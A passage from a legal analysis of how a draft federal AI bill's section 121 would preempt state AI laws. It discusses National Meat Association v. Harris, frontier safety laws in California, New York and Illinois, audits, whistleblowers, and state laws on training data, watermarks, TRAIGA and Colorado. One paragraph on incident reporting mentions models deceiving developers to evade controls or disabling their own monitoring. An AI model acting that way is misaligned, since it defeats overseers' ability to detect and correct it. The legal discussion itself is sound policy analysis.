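A state law that forbids developers to train models on stolen medical records would fail both tests. A law that forbids hospitals to buy any model trained on those records would pass the facial test, because it regulates what hospitals buy. It may still fail the functional test, because a developer that wants to sell to hospitals would have to change its training data.

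A facial test is predictable, but a legislature can get around it by rewording the law. A functional test is harder to evade, but judges need evidence about how companies would comply. The functional test also needs a limit, which the word "specifically" presumably provides, since even a tax on electricity affects training by making it more expensive.

Bullock expects courts to use a functional test, as they have for comparable language in federal laws on energy conservation, air pollution, meat inspection and trucking. Courts used it in those areas to stop states from avoiding preemption through clever drafting. The main example is a Supreme Court case about pigs. Bullock acknowledges that the language in all four areas is broader than "specifically regulating".

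### *National Meat Association v. Harris*

In 2008 the Humane Society released an undercover video of workers at a California slaughterhouse dragging, kicking and electroshocking sick and disabled cows. The largest beef recall in American history followed, and California amended its penal code to bar slaughterhouses from buying, receiving or butchering animals that could not walk, or selling their meat. Slaughterhouses also had to kill any such animal on their premises humanely and immediately. Violators faced up to a year in jail and a $20,000 fine.

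Federal law had different rules for the same animals. Under the Federal Meat Inspection Act, an inspector examines every animal on arrival. If a pig cannot walk but has no disease serious enough to condemn it, the slaughterhouse keeps it apart and slaughters it separately, and an inspector then decides whether people may eat the meat. The Act's preemption clause bars states from imposing requirements on a slaughterhouse's "premises, facilities and operations" that are "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones.

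The National Meat Association, a trade group, sued to stop California from applying its law to pig slaughterhouses. A district judge blocked enforcement, but a federal appeals court disagreed, reasoning that California had only decided which animals could become meat and had not regulated the slaughtering process. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court.

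Most of the California law was an easy case because the clause bars additional requirements as well as conflicting ones. It did not matter that a slaughterhouse could have obeyed both sets of rules by killing every such pig at once and discarding the meat. The ban on selling the meat was harder, since the federal Act does not normally prevent states from regulating slaughterhouses' sales. The Humane Society, which had joined the case to defend the law, argued that the sales ban applied only after a slaughterhouse had finished its operations, and at most gave slaughterhouses an incentive to change them. It relied on a 2005 decision about pesticide labels, in which the Court had distinguished a legal requirement from something that merely motivates a company's choice.

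Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, rejected this argument. California had made the sale a crime to enforce the rest of its law, so the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" to handle pigs as the other provisions required. If the ban survived, Kagan reasoned, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by prohibiting the sale of meat produced in some other way, which "would make a mockery" of the preemption clause. She also cited a 2004 case in which the Court had refused to let state rules escape preemption just because they regulated the purchase of a product and not its manufacture.

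### How far the comparison goes

The case is most relevant to a state law that forbids selling a model unless its developer trained it in a prescribed way. That law would control how developers train models, much as California's sales ban controlled how slaughterhouses operated. But the two federal preemption clauses differ, and some of the differences favor the states.

The Court said the meat clause "sweeps widely". It covers any additional or different requirement "with respect to" a slaughterhouse's operations, whereas section 121 covers only laws that specifically regulate development. But section 121 is stricter about state rules that match federal law. The meat clause lets a state punish conduct that federal law already forbids, because an identical rule is neither additional nor different. Section 121 applies whether or not the state rule differs from federal law, so California could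 not keep a development rule merely by rewriting it to match the federal one.

The exceptions probably matter more. The meat statute preserves state power over "other matters" but does not mention sales. Section 121 expressly protects state laws on the "distribution" and "offering" of products that incorporate a model, so a judge who followed Kagan's reasoning would have to explain why that exception did not apply.

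In 2011, the Supreme Court applied the plain wording of a similar exception. Federal law barred states from punishing businesses that employed unauthorized immigrants, "other than through licensing and similar laws". Arizona passed a law to suspend or revoke those businesses' licenses. Business groups argued that this was not really a licensing law, but the Court upheld it.

A state defending a condition on the sale of AI models would surely cite the Arizona case. But the federal ban in that case still stopped states from imposing fines, whereas section 121 would stop very little if a state could attach any training rule it liked to the sale of a model. A court would therefore probably strike down a condition of sale that dictates how a developer trains a model, but uphold a rule about how the product behaves once it is on sale.

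The pig case also has limits. The appeals court had relied on two earlier decisions upholding state bans on slaughtering horses for food. The Supreme Court took no position on those decisions but pointed out that a horse ban works "at a remove" from the slaughterhouse. No horses arrive under such a ban, so the state never tells a slaughterhouse what to do with one. A state ban on companion chatbots for children would be closer to the horse laws, because it would take a product off the market without telling anyone how to train a model.

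The trade group relied entirely on the express preemption clause and disclaimed any argument that California's law obstructed the purposes of the federal Act, according to *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a Center for Progressive Reform commentary from before the ruling. An AI company could make both arguments.

States might invoke the presumption against preemption, the principle that Congress does not displace states' traditional powers over health and safety unless it makes that purpose clear. In the 2005 pesticide case, the Supreme Court said that when a preemption clause has two plausible readings, judges should choose the one that disfavors preemption. But the Court did not mention the presumption in the pig case, and in a 2016 case about Puerto Rico's debts, it declined to apply the presumption to an express preemption clause and relied on the clause's plain wording. Lower courts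 have disagreed about whether the 2016 approach also applies to subjects that states have traditionally regulated. At best, then, the presumption is a tiebreaker that only some judges would use. Congress could settle the matter by adding a rule of narrow construction to the draft, as Anthropic has proposed.

### The dispute over the word "model"

Bullock concludes from these cases that section 121 would probably displace even a state law worded as a rule on deployment if the law functions mainly to regulate development, or if companies can realistically obey it only by changing how they develop AI. Bullock accepts that the exception for deployment and the word "specifically" would save some laws that affect development, but expects the clause to displace far more than the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

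*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, the reply from Out of Control, has no byline, but Neil Chilson probably wrote it. He is a lawyer who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies. A newsletter directory, Reletter's *Getting Out of Control*, lists the writers as "Neil" and Adam Thierer, and *About Neil* (2025), a biography prepared for a congressional hearing, credits Chilson with a book that has the same title as the newsletter.

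The main complaint in the reply is that Bullock often leaves out the word "model". The omission may be shorthand, since Bullock quotes the ban and the definition of development accurately, but it affects which laws would fail a functional test.

Restoring the word "model" barely changes Bullock's first category, because a law that functions mainly to regulate model development would still be at risk of preemption under a functional test. The second category becomes much smaller. A company that must change how it builds a chatbot can often do so without changing the model, by altering the instructions the chatbot receives or filtering its answers. Only laws that force a company to change how it trains a model, or how it evaluates one before release, would remain in the second category.

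Even that may be too many. Out of Control doubts that a court would find that a law on AI systems "specifically" regulates model development merely because companies have to change a model to comply. This is a good objection, because Bullock's second category depends on what companies can do in practice, while the clause also requires that the regulation be specific. Kagan struck down the sales ban because slaughterhouses had no other way to comply, but also because the ban enforced direct orders about how they handled pigs.

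The reply does not reject the functional test, but it says Bullock's analysis "could be entirely correct and still not matter much" because few existing state laws have the effect of regulating model development. It agrees that courts dislike clever rewording, but argues that a state that writes a law about deployment is following the draft's scheme, not evading it. That argument is right for a law about how a product behaves, but less convincing for a law that forbids the sale of a product unless the developer trained the model in a particular way.

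Out of Control also overstates what the deployment exception protects. It concludes that state laws regulating AI systems generally survive preemption. That is probably true of those laws as applied to a business that buys access to a finished model and does not change its weights. But if a company trains a new model for its own product, the exception does not clearly protect state rules on the company's work before release.

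Counting existing laws also doesn't answer Bullock's larger worry, which is about laws that states have not yet written. Bullock expects AI to become more capable and its risks harder to deny, and predicts that without preemption, states would pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that were politically unrealistic in 2026. Some of those laws would probably regulate how companies train models. The clause's effect therefore depends on what laws states would have passed without it, as well as on how courts read it.

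The sponsors could resolve part of the disagreement by amending the text. Bullock suggests that if they believe the clause displaces only laws like the three frontier safety laws, they should say so clearly, and predicts that many of the draft's opponents would then support it or become neutral. Replacing "specifically" with "expressly" would be a smaller change that would point courts toward a facial test, but states could then avoid preemption more easily by rewording their laws.

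### A rule on self-harm, drafted three ways

A state that wants to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm could impose a duty on those who train models, a duty on those who run chatbots, or a general rule on all businesses.

| Version | Facial test | Functional test |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must train language models not to encourage self-harm | Preempted | Preempted |
| Anyone who offers a chatbot must prevent it from encouraging users to harm themselves | Survives | Probably survives if operators can comply without changing a model; otherwise uncertain |
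| No business may encourage its customers to harm themselves | Survives | Very probably survives |

The training duty explicitly and directly regulates model development. Calling it a child safety law would not prevent preemption, because section 121 has no exception for particular subjects.

The choice of test matters for the operator's duty. ARI argues that rules against chatbots encouraging self-harm are development-level requirements "by definition", because a company can comply only by training the model differently. ARI makes this argument to oppose the draft, but if section 121 became law, the same argument would be the chatbot companies' best one for striking down such rules, and state attorneys general would have to argue the opposite.

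The attorneys general would have a good case. In discussing an Idaho chatbot law, Out of Control lists many measures that do not change the model, including filters on the chatbot's answers, parental controls, human review and procedures for directing users in crisis to help. It adds that many companies that build chatbots do not develop their own models. ARI is therefore wrong that retraining is the only way to comply, though retraining may well be the most effective.

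The strictness of the duty would also matter. If the law requires reasonable precautions, an operator can probably comply with filters and procedures. If it penalizes the operator for every harmful reply, filters that miss one reply in ten thousand may not be enough, and the operator may decide it has to retrain the model or buy a different one. According to Bullock, section 121 might or might not displace chatbot laws that operators could realistically satisfy only through training or fine-tuning. The state could argue that its law prescribes a result and leaves the method to the company, so it gives the company a reason to retrain but doesn't require it. That argument would be much weaker if the state also required operators to use only models trained on approved safety data, since that requirement would closely resemble California's ban on selling the pork.

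The answer could differ from one company to another. The Supreme Court blocked California's law only as it applied to federally inspected pig slaughterhouses. A judge could similarly exempt a company that proved it could comply only by retraining its model, and leave the duty in force for everyone else. Gathering evidence on that would take time. The pig case ran from 2008 to January 2012, longer than section 121 would last. A district judge's early order blocking or refusing to block a law might therefore be the only ruling that mattered for many companies and states.

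The general rule is the safest for the state. It does not mention AI, it applies to a diet club as much as to a chatbot, and section 121 exempts generally applicable laws. The pig case supports the same result, since Kagan wrote that general laws, such as building codes and workplace safety rules, usually still apply to slaughterhouses. Some doubt would remain if the legislature passed the rule soon after a chatbot scandal and debated only AI, because the rule would then resemble Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which has general wording but an obvious AI purpose.

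The remedy might be more open to a preemption challenge than the rule. If the attorney general won and asked the court to make the company retrain its model, the company could object that the order itself regulated model development. A judge could avoid that question by ordering the company to stop the harmful replies and letting it choose how.

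## State frontier safety laws and the federal rules that would replace them

Of the state laws, section 121 would most clearly displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. All three name frontier models in their text and regulate how developers assess and control those models' dangers, so the choice between a facial and a functional test hardly matters for them. The draft would replace these laws with similar federal duties.

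### What the three states require

The three laws share most of their definitions. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a frontier model. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

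Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report is short and covers details such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what they do to reduce that risk, and how they keep the weights from being stolen. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. None of the three states requires a company to get approval before it releases a model.

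As of early December 2026, only SB 53 is in force. It has applied since January, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the amendments, signed in March 2026, brought the act into line with SB 53 and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules and enforce them. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

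Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, a month after the sponsors released the draft. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) singles out the law's annual independent audit, which neither of the other states requires. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Fines in New York and Illinois can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

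Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a de facto national standard. Lawmakers quoted by Dougherty (2026) estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. But the New York and Illinois laws already differ from California's on deadlines and fines, and the Illinois law also differs on audits.

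### Why the clause reaches these laws

A safety framework is largely a plan for evaluating a model and deciding whether it is safe to release, and section 121 counts that work as development. The three laws are also not generally applicable.

Lawyers who disagree about the rest of the clause mostly agree that it would preempt these three state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the clause to affect laws like these most. Bullock reports that the commentators who read the clause most narrowly think it would preempt these laws and little else. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" all three.

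Parts of each law might survive. Section 121 preserves state laws on activities "upon or after" deployment. Companies file their transparency reports at release, and many safety incidents happen after it. New York could cite its own bill, in which the New York State Senate (2026) found that incident reporting helps in "monitoring of the post-deployment impacts" of AI. A judge who read the deployment exception literally might strike down New York's framework requirement but leave its incident reporting in place for released models. A company would reply that a second reporting system obstructs the federal one, an implied preemption argument that section 121 does not rule out.

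### What the draft would require instead

Section 111 of the draft closely resembles SB 53. Within a year of enactment, large frontier developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Frontier developers above the $50 million revenue floor would have to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days of discovering them, and to law enforcement within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

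Section 112 goes further than any state law. Large frontier developers would have to hire an independent verification organization within a year of enactment and undergo an audit every six months. CAISI would license these auditors, and could refuse or revoke a license if an auditor was not independent of the AI industry or used obsolete methods. (The sponsors' later bill confines this kind of assessment to "very large" frontier developers.)

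An Illinois auditor checks whether a company did what the law and its own framework require. A federal auditor would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The draft's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That comparison is hard. If a model might speed up the search for new antibiotics but slightly raises the chance of an engineered pandemic, two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions. A very useful model could also pass while posing a risk that many people would consider far too high.

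CAISI would need to grow quickly to carry out these duties. The draft authorizes $100 million a year for it through 2029, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. That amount is nearly seven times the current $15 million, though Trahan's office calls it an order of magnitude more. CAISI could also charge fees to auditors and large developers.

| Duty | State laws | The draft |
|---|---|---|
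| Safety framework | Large developers; from 2028 in Illinois | Large developers, within a year of enactment |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days |
| What counts as an incident | Mostly events that cause harm, plus dangerous deception by a model | No harm needed; deception not listed |
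| Summaries of internal-use risks | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | A confidential channel, but no clear duty to use it |
| Audits | Illinois only: yearly, on compliance, with a published report | Every six months, on compliance and adequacy, with a confidential report |
| Licensing of auditors | None | By CAISI |
| Maximum fine | $1 million in California; $1 million, then $3 million in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |
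| Filings on company ownership | New York and Illinois | None |

### What the public would gain and lose

The incident rules are hard to rank, because the draft has a longer reporting deadline than New York and Illinois but covers more events. If a thief copied the weights of an unreleased model and nobody was hurt, the draft would treat the theft as a critical safety incident and require the company to report it within 15 days. The state laws would not require a report, because they count theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury.

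The 72-hour deadline matters more once harm has occurred, or when a model deceives its developer. The state laws cover a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft omits this provision. The draft may still cover some of these cases, because it lists "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" and "loss of control", and a model that switched off its own monitoring would arguably cause one or the other. But it defines neither term, so a company that wanted to avoid a report could decide that an odd episode during internal coding work was not serious enough to count. The sponsors could easily fix this by copying the wording of the state laws.

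The New York and Illinois laws also allow the state to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. Congress could therefore spare companies duplicate reports without preempting state laws. It would probably have to adopt the 72-hour deadline first, because a 15-day deadline is hard to describe as equivalent.

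The $50 million floor would probably exempt few companies other than start-ups that rely on investors' money. Training a frontier model is expensive, and the draft counts affiliates' revenue, so a subsidiary of a large technology company would not be exempt.

The loss is clearer for internal use. The New York and Illinois laws require large developers to report internal-use risks through a designated channel. Section 111 orders CAISI to set up a similar channel but does not clearly require anyone to use it. Future of Privacy Forum lists the federal channel as something the draft adds to the state laws, although these two states already have one. A federal safety framework would still have to cover internal use, and the auditors would check it, so CAISI would still have some information about these risks.

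The draft also weakens the ban on false statements. New York and Illinois forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Section 111 forbids only knowingly false statements, and only in transparency reports. If a chief executive misled the public about a model's dangers in an interview, a state would have to rely on its general consumer protection law.

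Audit reports would be less public too. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives a large developer 30 days to publish the auditor's report, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security. Under section 112 of the federal draft, the report goes to CAISI and to any state attorney general who asks to receive such reports. The draft exempts the report from the Freedom of Information Act, and CAISI would publish only summaries that combine the findings of many audits. Although the federal audit is more demanding, customers and researchers would learn less about a particular company from it than from the Illinois audit.

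The draft would also leave an enforcement gap at the start. Section 121 has no delayed effective date, so state frameworks would stop being enforceable on the day the draft became law, while large developers would have up to a year to publish federal ones. CAISI would have 180 days to set up its incident reporting system. Most companies would probably keep following the frameworks they had already published, but for months nobody could fine them for breaking one. Since the federal duties expire after three years, the framework and audit requirements might bind companies for only two. Congress could close the gap by preempting each state duty only when its federal replacement took effect.

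### Fines and the role of state attorneys general

The federal fines are lower than the state ones for a single, brief violation by a repeat offender, which could cost $3 million in New York but $1 million under the draft. They are probably higher for violations that continue, contrary to Future of Privacy Forum's suggestion that the federal fines may be less stringent. The draft counts each day as a separate violation, so a company that published its framework 100 days late could owe the federal government $100 million, whereas the state laws do not clearly provide for daily fines.

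State attorneys general would keep a substantial role in enforcement. Any of them could opt in to receive the confidential incident and audit reports, and then sue for federal fines or a court order. Those in states without frontier laws would gain a power they do not have now. Trahan's office presents this as a safeguard, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure".

The safeguard depends on the federal government in two ways. State attorneys general could sue only after opting in under rules that the Commerce Department and CAISI would write, so slow rulemaking could keep them from suing. The US attorney general could also take over a case. A federal suit over the same violation would block a new state suit or suspend an existing one, and the state could resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding resolution on the merits. A lenient federal settlement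 might therefore end a stronger state case. But if federal officials did nothing, which seems to be what most worries Trahan's office, a state that had opted in could sue on its own.

### Whistleblower protection

Section 113 bars companies from punishing employees or contractors who report a violation of federal law related to AI. A worker fired for such a report could get the job back, with double back pay and compensation, and could go to court if the Labor Department had not decided the case within 180 days. The section covers all of a company's employees, while SB 315 covers only those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

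Bullock considers the lack of effective protection "a serious defect". Section 113 would not protect an engineer who warned the government about a dangerous but legal experiment, and few federal laws restrict how companies develop AI. A separate Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody had broken the law. SB 53 already protects safety staff who report such a danger when it arises from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 and SB 315 also require frontier developers to tell these employees about their rights and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, but section 113 requires neither.

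The draft might not displace state whistleblower protections. They regulate how a company treats its staff, not how it trains a model, so a court could find that they do not "specifically" regulate development. But a court could also find that they do, because they apply only to frontier developers, and the sponsors wrote in a Bloomberg Government op-ed that one national framework should cover state efforts including whistleblower protections. The sponsors would give up little by adding a sentence to preserve them, because protecting an employee in California does not force a company to build a different model for Texas.

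### Whether federal rulemaking would make the duties stronger

Much of the draft's advantage over the state laws depends on rules that federal agencies have not yet written. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a barebones framework that describes its safety practices in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more. Section 111 of the draft would let the Commerce Department set the "minimum quality" of frameworks and reports, so a vague document might no longer be enough to comply.

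Bullock makes a similar argument about audits. Illinois bars a developer and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and from tying payment to the audit's result, but an auditor known for being difficult may still lose business. SB 315 gives no agency explicit power to write audit rules. It requires only "demonstrated competence" and the use of accepted standards, of which the field has few. CAISI could set detailed standards and enforce them through its licenses.

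The argument is strong against California and Illinois, but weaker against New York, whose Department of Financial Services can also write rules. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could, partly for constitutional reasons. That may be right, but it is untested, because the New York department's powers under the RAISE Act do not begin until January 2027.

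The Commerce Department might also put little effort into the federal rules. The draft requires CAISI to write rules for licensing auditors, but only allows Commerce to set minimum standards for frameworks. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, and accepts that the plan relies on officials to do a decent job even though they may not consider it a priority. Bullock still wants the legal powers in place, because a later incident could change officials' minds faster than Congress could pass a law.

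The audits have a more serious weakness. Bullock warns that a company might not have to do anything meaningful about an auditor's recommendations, and the draft's text supports that concern. After an audit, the company must describe the corrective actions it has taken, "if any". Section 112 fines companies for failing to hire an auditor, denying access, failing to file the post-audit report or keep records, and misrepresenting the facts in that report, but not for leaving a danger uncorrected.

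Some audit findings would still have legal force. If an auditor found that a company had broken its own framework, the company would have violated section 111, and a federal or state attorney general could seek daily fines and a court order. But if a company faithfully followed a poor framework, the auditor could call its safeguards inadequate, and the company could file its report on time and leave the safeguards unchanged.

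CAISI might fill the gap through its regulations, which must cover the circumstances "mandating corrective action". Commerce could also set thresholds for managing catastrophic risk under section 111, which has its own fines. Bullock is wary of relying on such powers because courts have become skeptical of agencies that read their authority broadly. Section 102 gives companies another argument against fines. When private organizations provide information to CAISI, it bars governments from using that information to regulate the activities it concerns. The clause makes most sense for information that companies volunteer, and the same section tells CAISI to refer problems found in audits for enforcement. But the clause has no explicit exception for audit reports.

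Even a nonbinding audit would add something, because no state requires an outside judgment on whether a company's safeguards are good enough. CAISI would learn which companies were ignoring their auditors, and could tell Congress. But that is a small gain for states that would lose the power to set stricter rules. Trahan's office has signaled that it may be willing to fix both the whistleblower section and the enforcement of audits. Making private auditors' opinions binding on their own could raise constitutional objections, since courts limit how much regulatory power Congress can give to private organizations. A safer amendment would let CAISI review an auditor's finding, hear the company's reply and order a correction, with the same daily fine for ignoring the order.

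## State laws on training data, discrimination, chatbots and deepfakes

Most state AI laws do not concern frontier models, and lawyers disagree about how many of them section 121 would displace. Bullock thinks it would "almost certainly" displace California's law on training data, a Texas law against harmful AI systems, Colorado's law on automated decisions and some of California's privacy regulations. Out of Control largely agrees about the training-data law and one of the privacy regulations, but not about the Texas or Colorado laws. The wording of the state laws settles much of this dispute.

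### The list from Trahan's office

Apart from the frontier safety laws, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names two California laws that the draft would preempt: AB 2013, on training data, and part of SB 942, on watermarks. The office introduces them with "including", so there may be others.

The office's own document and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* both list SB 942. Your AI Reference (2026), a news digest that credits Roll Call, instead lists "a portion of AB 1008", a privacy law that is not on the office's list. Roll Call also points out that the office speaks of "federalizing" the frontier laws and "preempting" the others, although the draft makes no such distinction.

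### AB 2013: summaries of training data

AB 2013 applies to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, video or audio. Before making such a system, or any substantial modification to it, available to Californians, a developer must describe on its website the data used to train the system. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, lists twelve items to disclose, including who owns the datasets, roughly how large they are, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defense systems available only to federal bodies.

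The duty began on 1 January 2026. The AI company xAI sued to block it, but in March a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge faulted the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". By July the case was before a federal appeals court. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a brief there on the public's need for more transparency, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

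California would have two arguments against preemption. One is that AB 2013 requires companies to publish a summary of their training data but doesn't restrict which data they use or how they train. The other is that this duty arises only when a company offers a system to the public, and section 121 preserves state laws on activities "upon or after" deployment.

The timing argument is weak because the company must post the summary before release. The disclosure argument is better, but a judge would notice that almost every item on the list concerns how the company built its model. Even Out of Control, which reads the clause narrowly, accepts that AB 2013's provisions on model training data arguably regulate model development. Since the sponsor's office and Bullock also expect preemption, the clause would probably displace the law.

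A small part of AB 2013 might survive. The law counts testing and validating as training, and it applies to anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" a system. Suppose a company builds a homework tutor on another company's model without changing its weights. AB 2013 requires the company to describe the data it used to test the tutor. California could keep enforcing that duty because, under section 121, the company has not developed a model. But the state could not require the model's developer to describe its training data.

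The frontier transparency reports that Trahan's office offers in its place would probably not cover training data. Neither the office's section-by-section summary nor Future of Privacy Forum lists it among the reports' contents. A musician would therefore probably not learn from a federal report whether even one of the largest companies had trained a model on copyrighted recordings.

### SB 942: watermarks

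According to Trahan's office, SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video that their systems generate. The office says the draft would preempt part of the law, without specifying which, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop voluntary federal standards in its place. Section 102 of the draft, however, has CAISI write the voluntary guidelines on watermarking.

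SB 942 is a surprising inclusion on the list because a watermark goes on a product's output, which the public sees only after release. A company can often add the mark with ordinary software after the model produces an image, without changing the model. Some techniques do train the model to add the mark, and a state rule that required one of them would regulate model development. But a rule that requires marked images and lets the company choose the method looks more like a rule on the "offering, or use" of a product, which section 121 preserves. Most of SB 942 would probably survive on that reasoning, despite what the office expects.

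Companies could still use the office's view against other state laws. If a sponsor of the draft thinks a watermarking duty partly regulates model development, a chatbot company could argue the same about a duty to prevent harmful replies. The sponsors could prevent this by stating which part of SB 942 they mean and why.

### AB 1008: personal information inside AI systems

AB 1008 amends the California Consumer Privacy Act, which gives people rights over the information that businesses hold about them. It specifies that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information", as quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Letter on AB 1008* (2024). The concern, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, is that systems may train on email addresses or health information and later reveal them to users.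 California enacted the amendment in September 2024, and AI Law Wiki's *California AB 1008* lists it as in force.

The amendment extends a definition and does not prohibit any kind of training. It lets someone who finds that a chatbot outputs their home address argue that the privacy act applies to the system as well as to the company's customer database. The Future of Privacy Forum warned in 2024 that the bill left important ambiguities for regulators to resolve, and pointed to research by European data protection authorities on whether large language models store personal data.

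AB 1008 would very probably survive preemption. It belongs to a general privacy statute, names AI systems only as one example, and matters mostly once people are using a product. It is less clear whether the law could require a company to remove someone's information from a model's weights. If the company could comply only by retraining, it might argue that the requirement regulated the development of its next model. That argument would fail if the company could block the information with a filter instead.

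### Two meanings of "developer"

Much of the disagreement about Texas and Colorado comes from differing definitions of "developer". Section 121 applies the term to those who train or fine-tune a model, whereas state laws generally apply it to whoever builds an AI system. In Texas, a developer is a person who "develops an artificial intelligence system" that someone provides in the state. Colorado's definition is broader because it includes a company that merely "offers, sells, leases, licenses" a decision tool.

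A Denver company that buys access to a language model, writes instructions for ranking prospective tenants and sells the result to landlords would be a developer under both Texas and Colorado law. Its work would not count as development under section 121, because it didn't change the model's weights. Colorado's law also covers tools that don't contain a model. It applies to technology that "processes personal data and uses computation" to help make decisions about people, which can include a scoring formula that a programmer wrote by hand.

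A state duty on "developers" is therefore not necessarily a rule on model development. But some companies develop both models and systems. If the Denver company trained its own model on past evictions, a state rule on how it did so could fall under the ban. The state might then be unable to enforce that rule against the Denver company, but still able to enforce the same provision against a competitor that didn't train its own model.

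### TRAIGA: Texas's bans on harmful systems

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which took effect on 1 January 2026, mostly prohibits building or releasing AI systems for harmful purposes. Under the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*, nobody may "develop or deploy" a system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Nobody may "develop or distribute" a system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes, or one that intentionally simulates sexual conversation while imitating a child. Other provisions restrict government agencies, for example by banning social scoring.

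Bullock treats the bans on developing such systems as regulation of development. Out of Control replies that TRAIGA regulates systems, not models, and "specifically prohibits any enforcement against AI model development", because the attorney general cannot seek civil penalties over a system nobody has deployed.

The claim about enforcement is overstated, because the provision bars only an action "to collect a civil penalty". It doesn't mention the attorney general's separate power to ask a court to stop further violations. Read literally, TRAIGA would allow Texas to seek an order against a company that was still building a prohibited system. Once the company deployed the system, Texas could also seek penalties for its development, up to $200,000 for a violation that could not be cured.

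Out of Control makes a stronger case about the rest of the law. TRAIGA never mentions models, and most of its bans depend on intent. A company that doesn't intend its product to encourage suicide, for example, doesn't have to change how it trains a model to comply with that ban. Under the statute, a discriminatory effect alone is not enough to prove intent to discriminate. It is hard to argue that such a law specifically regulates model development.

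TRAIGA's use of the word "develop" could still conflict with section 121 in some cases. Fine-tuning an image model solely to produce child sexual abuse material would be model development under section 121, so Texas might be unable to use TRAIGA to stop it. A court could block enforcement of "develop" as applied to training a model and leave "deploy" and "distribute" in force.

Texas would lose little from such a ruling. Its ban on systems for making abuse images and deepfakes refers to existing crimes in the state's penal code, and its ban on discrimination covers only conduct that civil rights law already forbids. Those general laws would remain in force. The rule about imitating a child in sexual conversation uses a definition from the penal code but does not refer to an offense there, so Texas would need the ban on distribution to enforce it.

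TRAIGA forbids government bodies to "develop or deploy" certain systems that identify people from their biometric data without consent. Section 121 has no exception for rules that a state makes for its own agencies, so read literally, it would stop Texas from forbidding its own police to train a facial recognition model. A court would probably avoid that reading, since judges expect very clear language before they let Congress interfere with how a state governs itself. The sponsors could remove the doubt by adding a short exception for states' own projects.

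### Colorado SB 189: automated decisions

Colorado's SB 189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, covers tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or government services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that SB 189 replaced the state's 2024 act on "high-risk" AI with a law based on transparency, documentation and consumer rights.

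Its duties begin on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the attorney general's agreement to pause enforcement in xAI's lawsuit also covers any replacement for the 2024 act, and lasts until the court rules on the company's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to file the request until 28 days after the state completes its rules. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules on 11 August and invited comments until 26 October.

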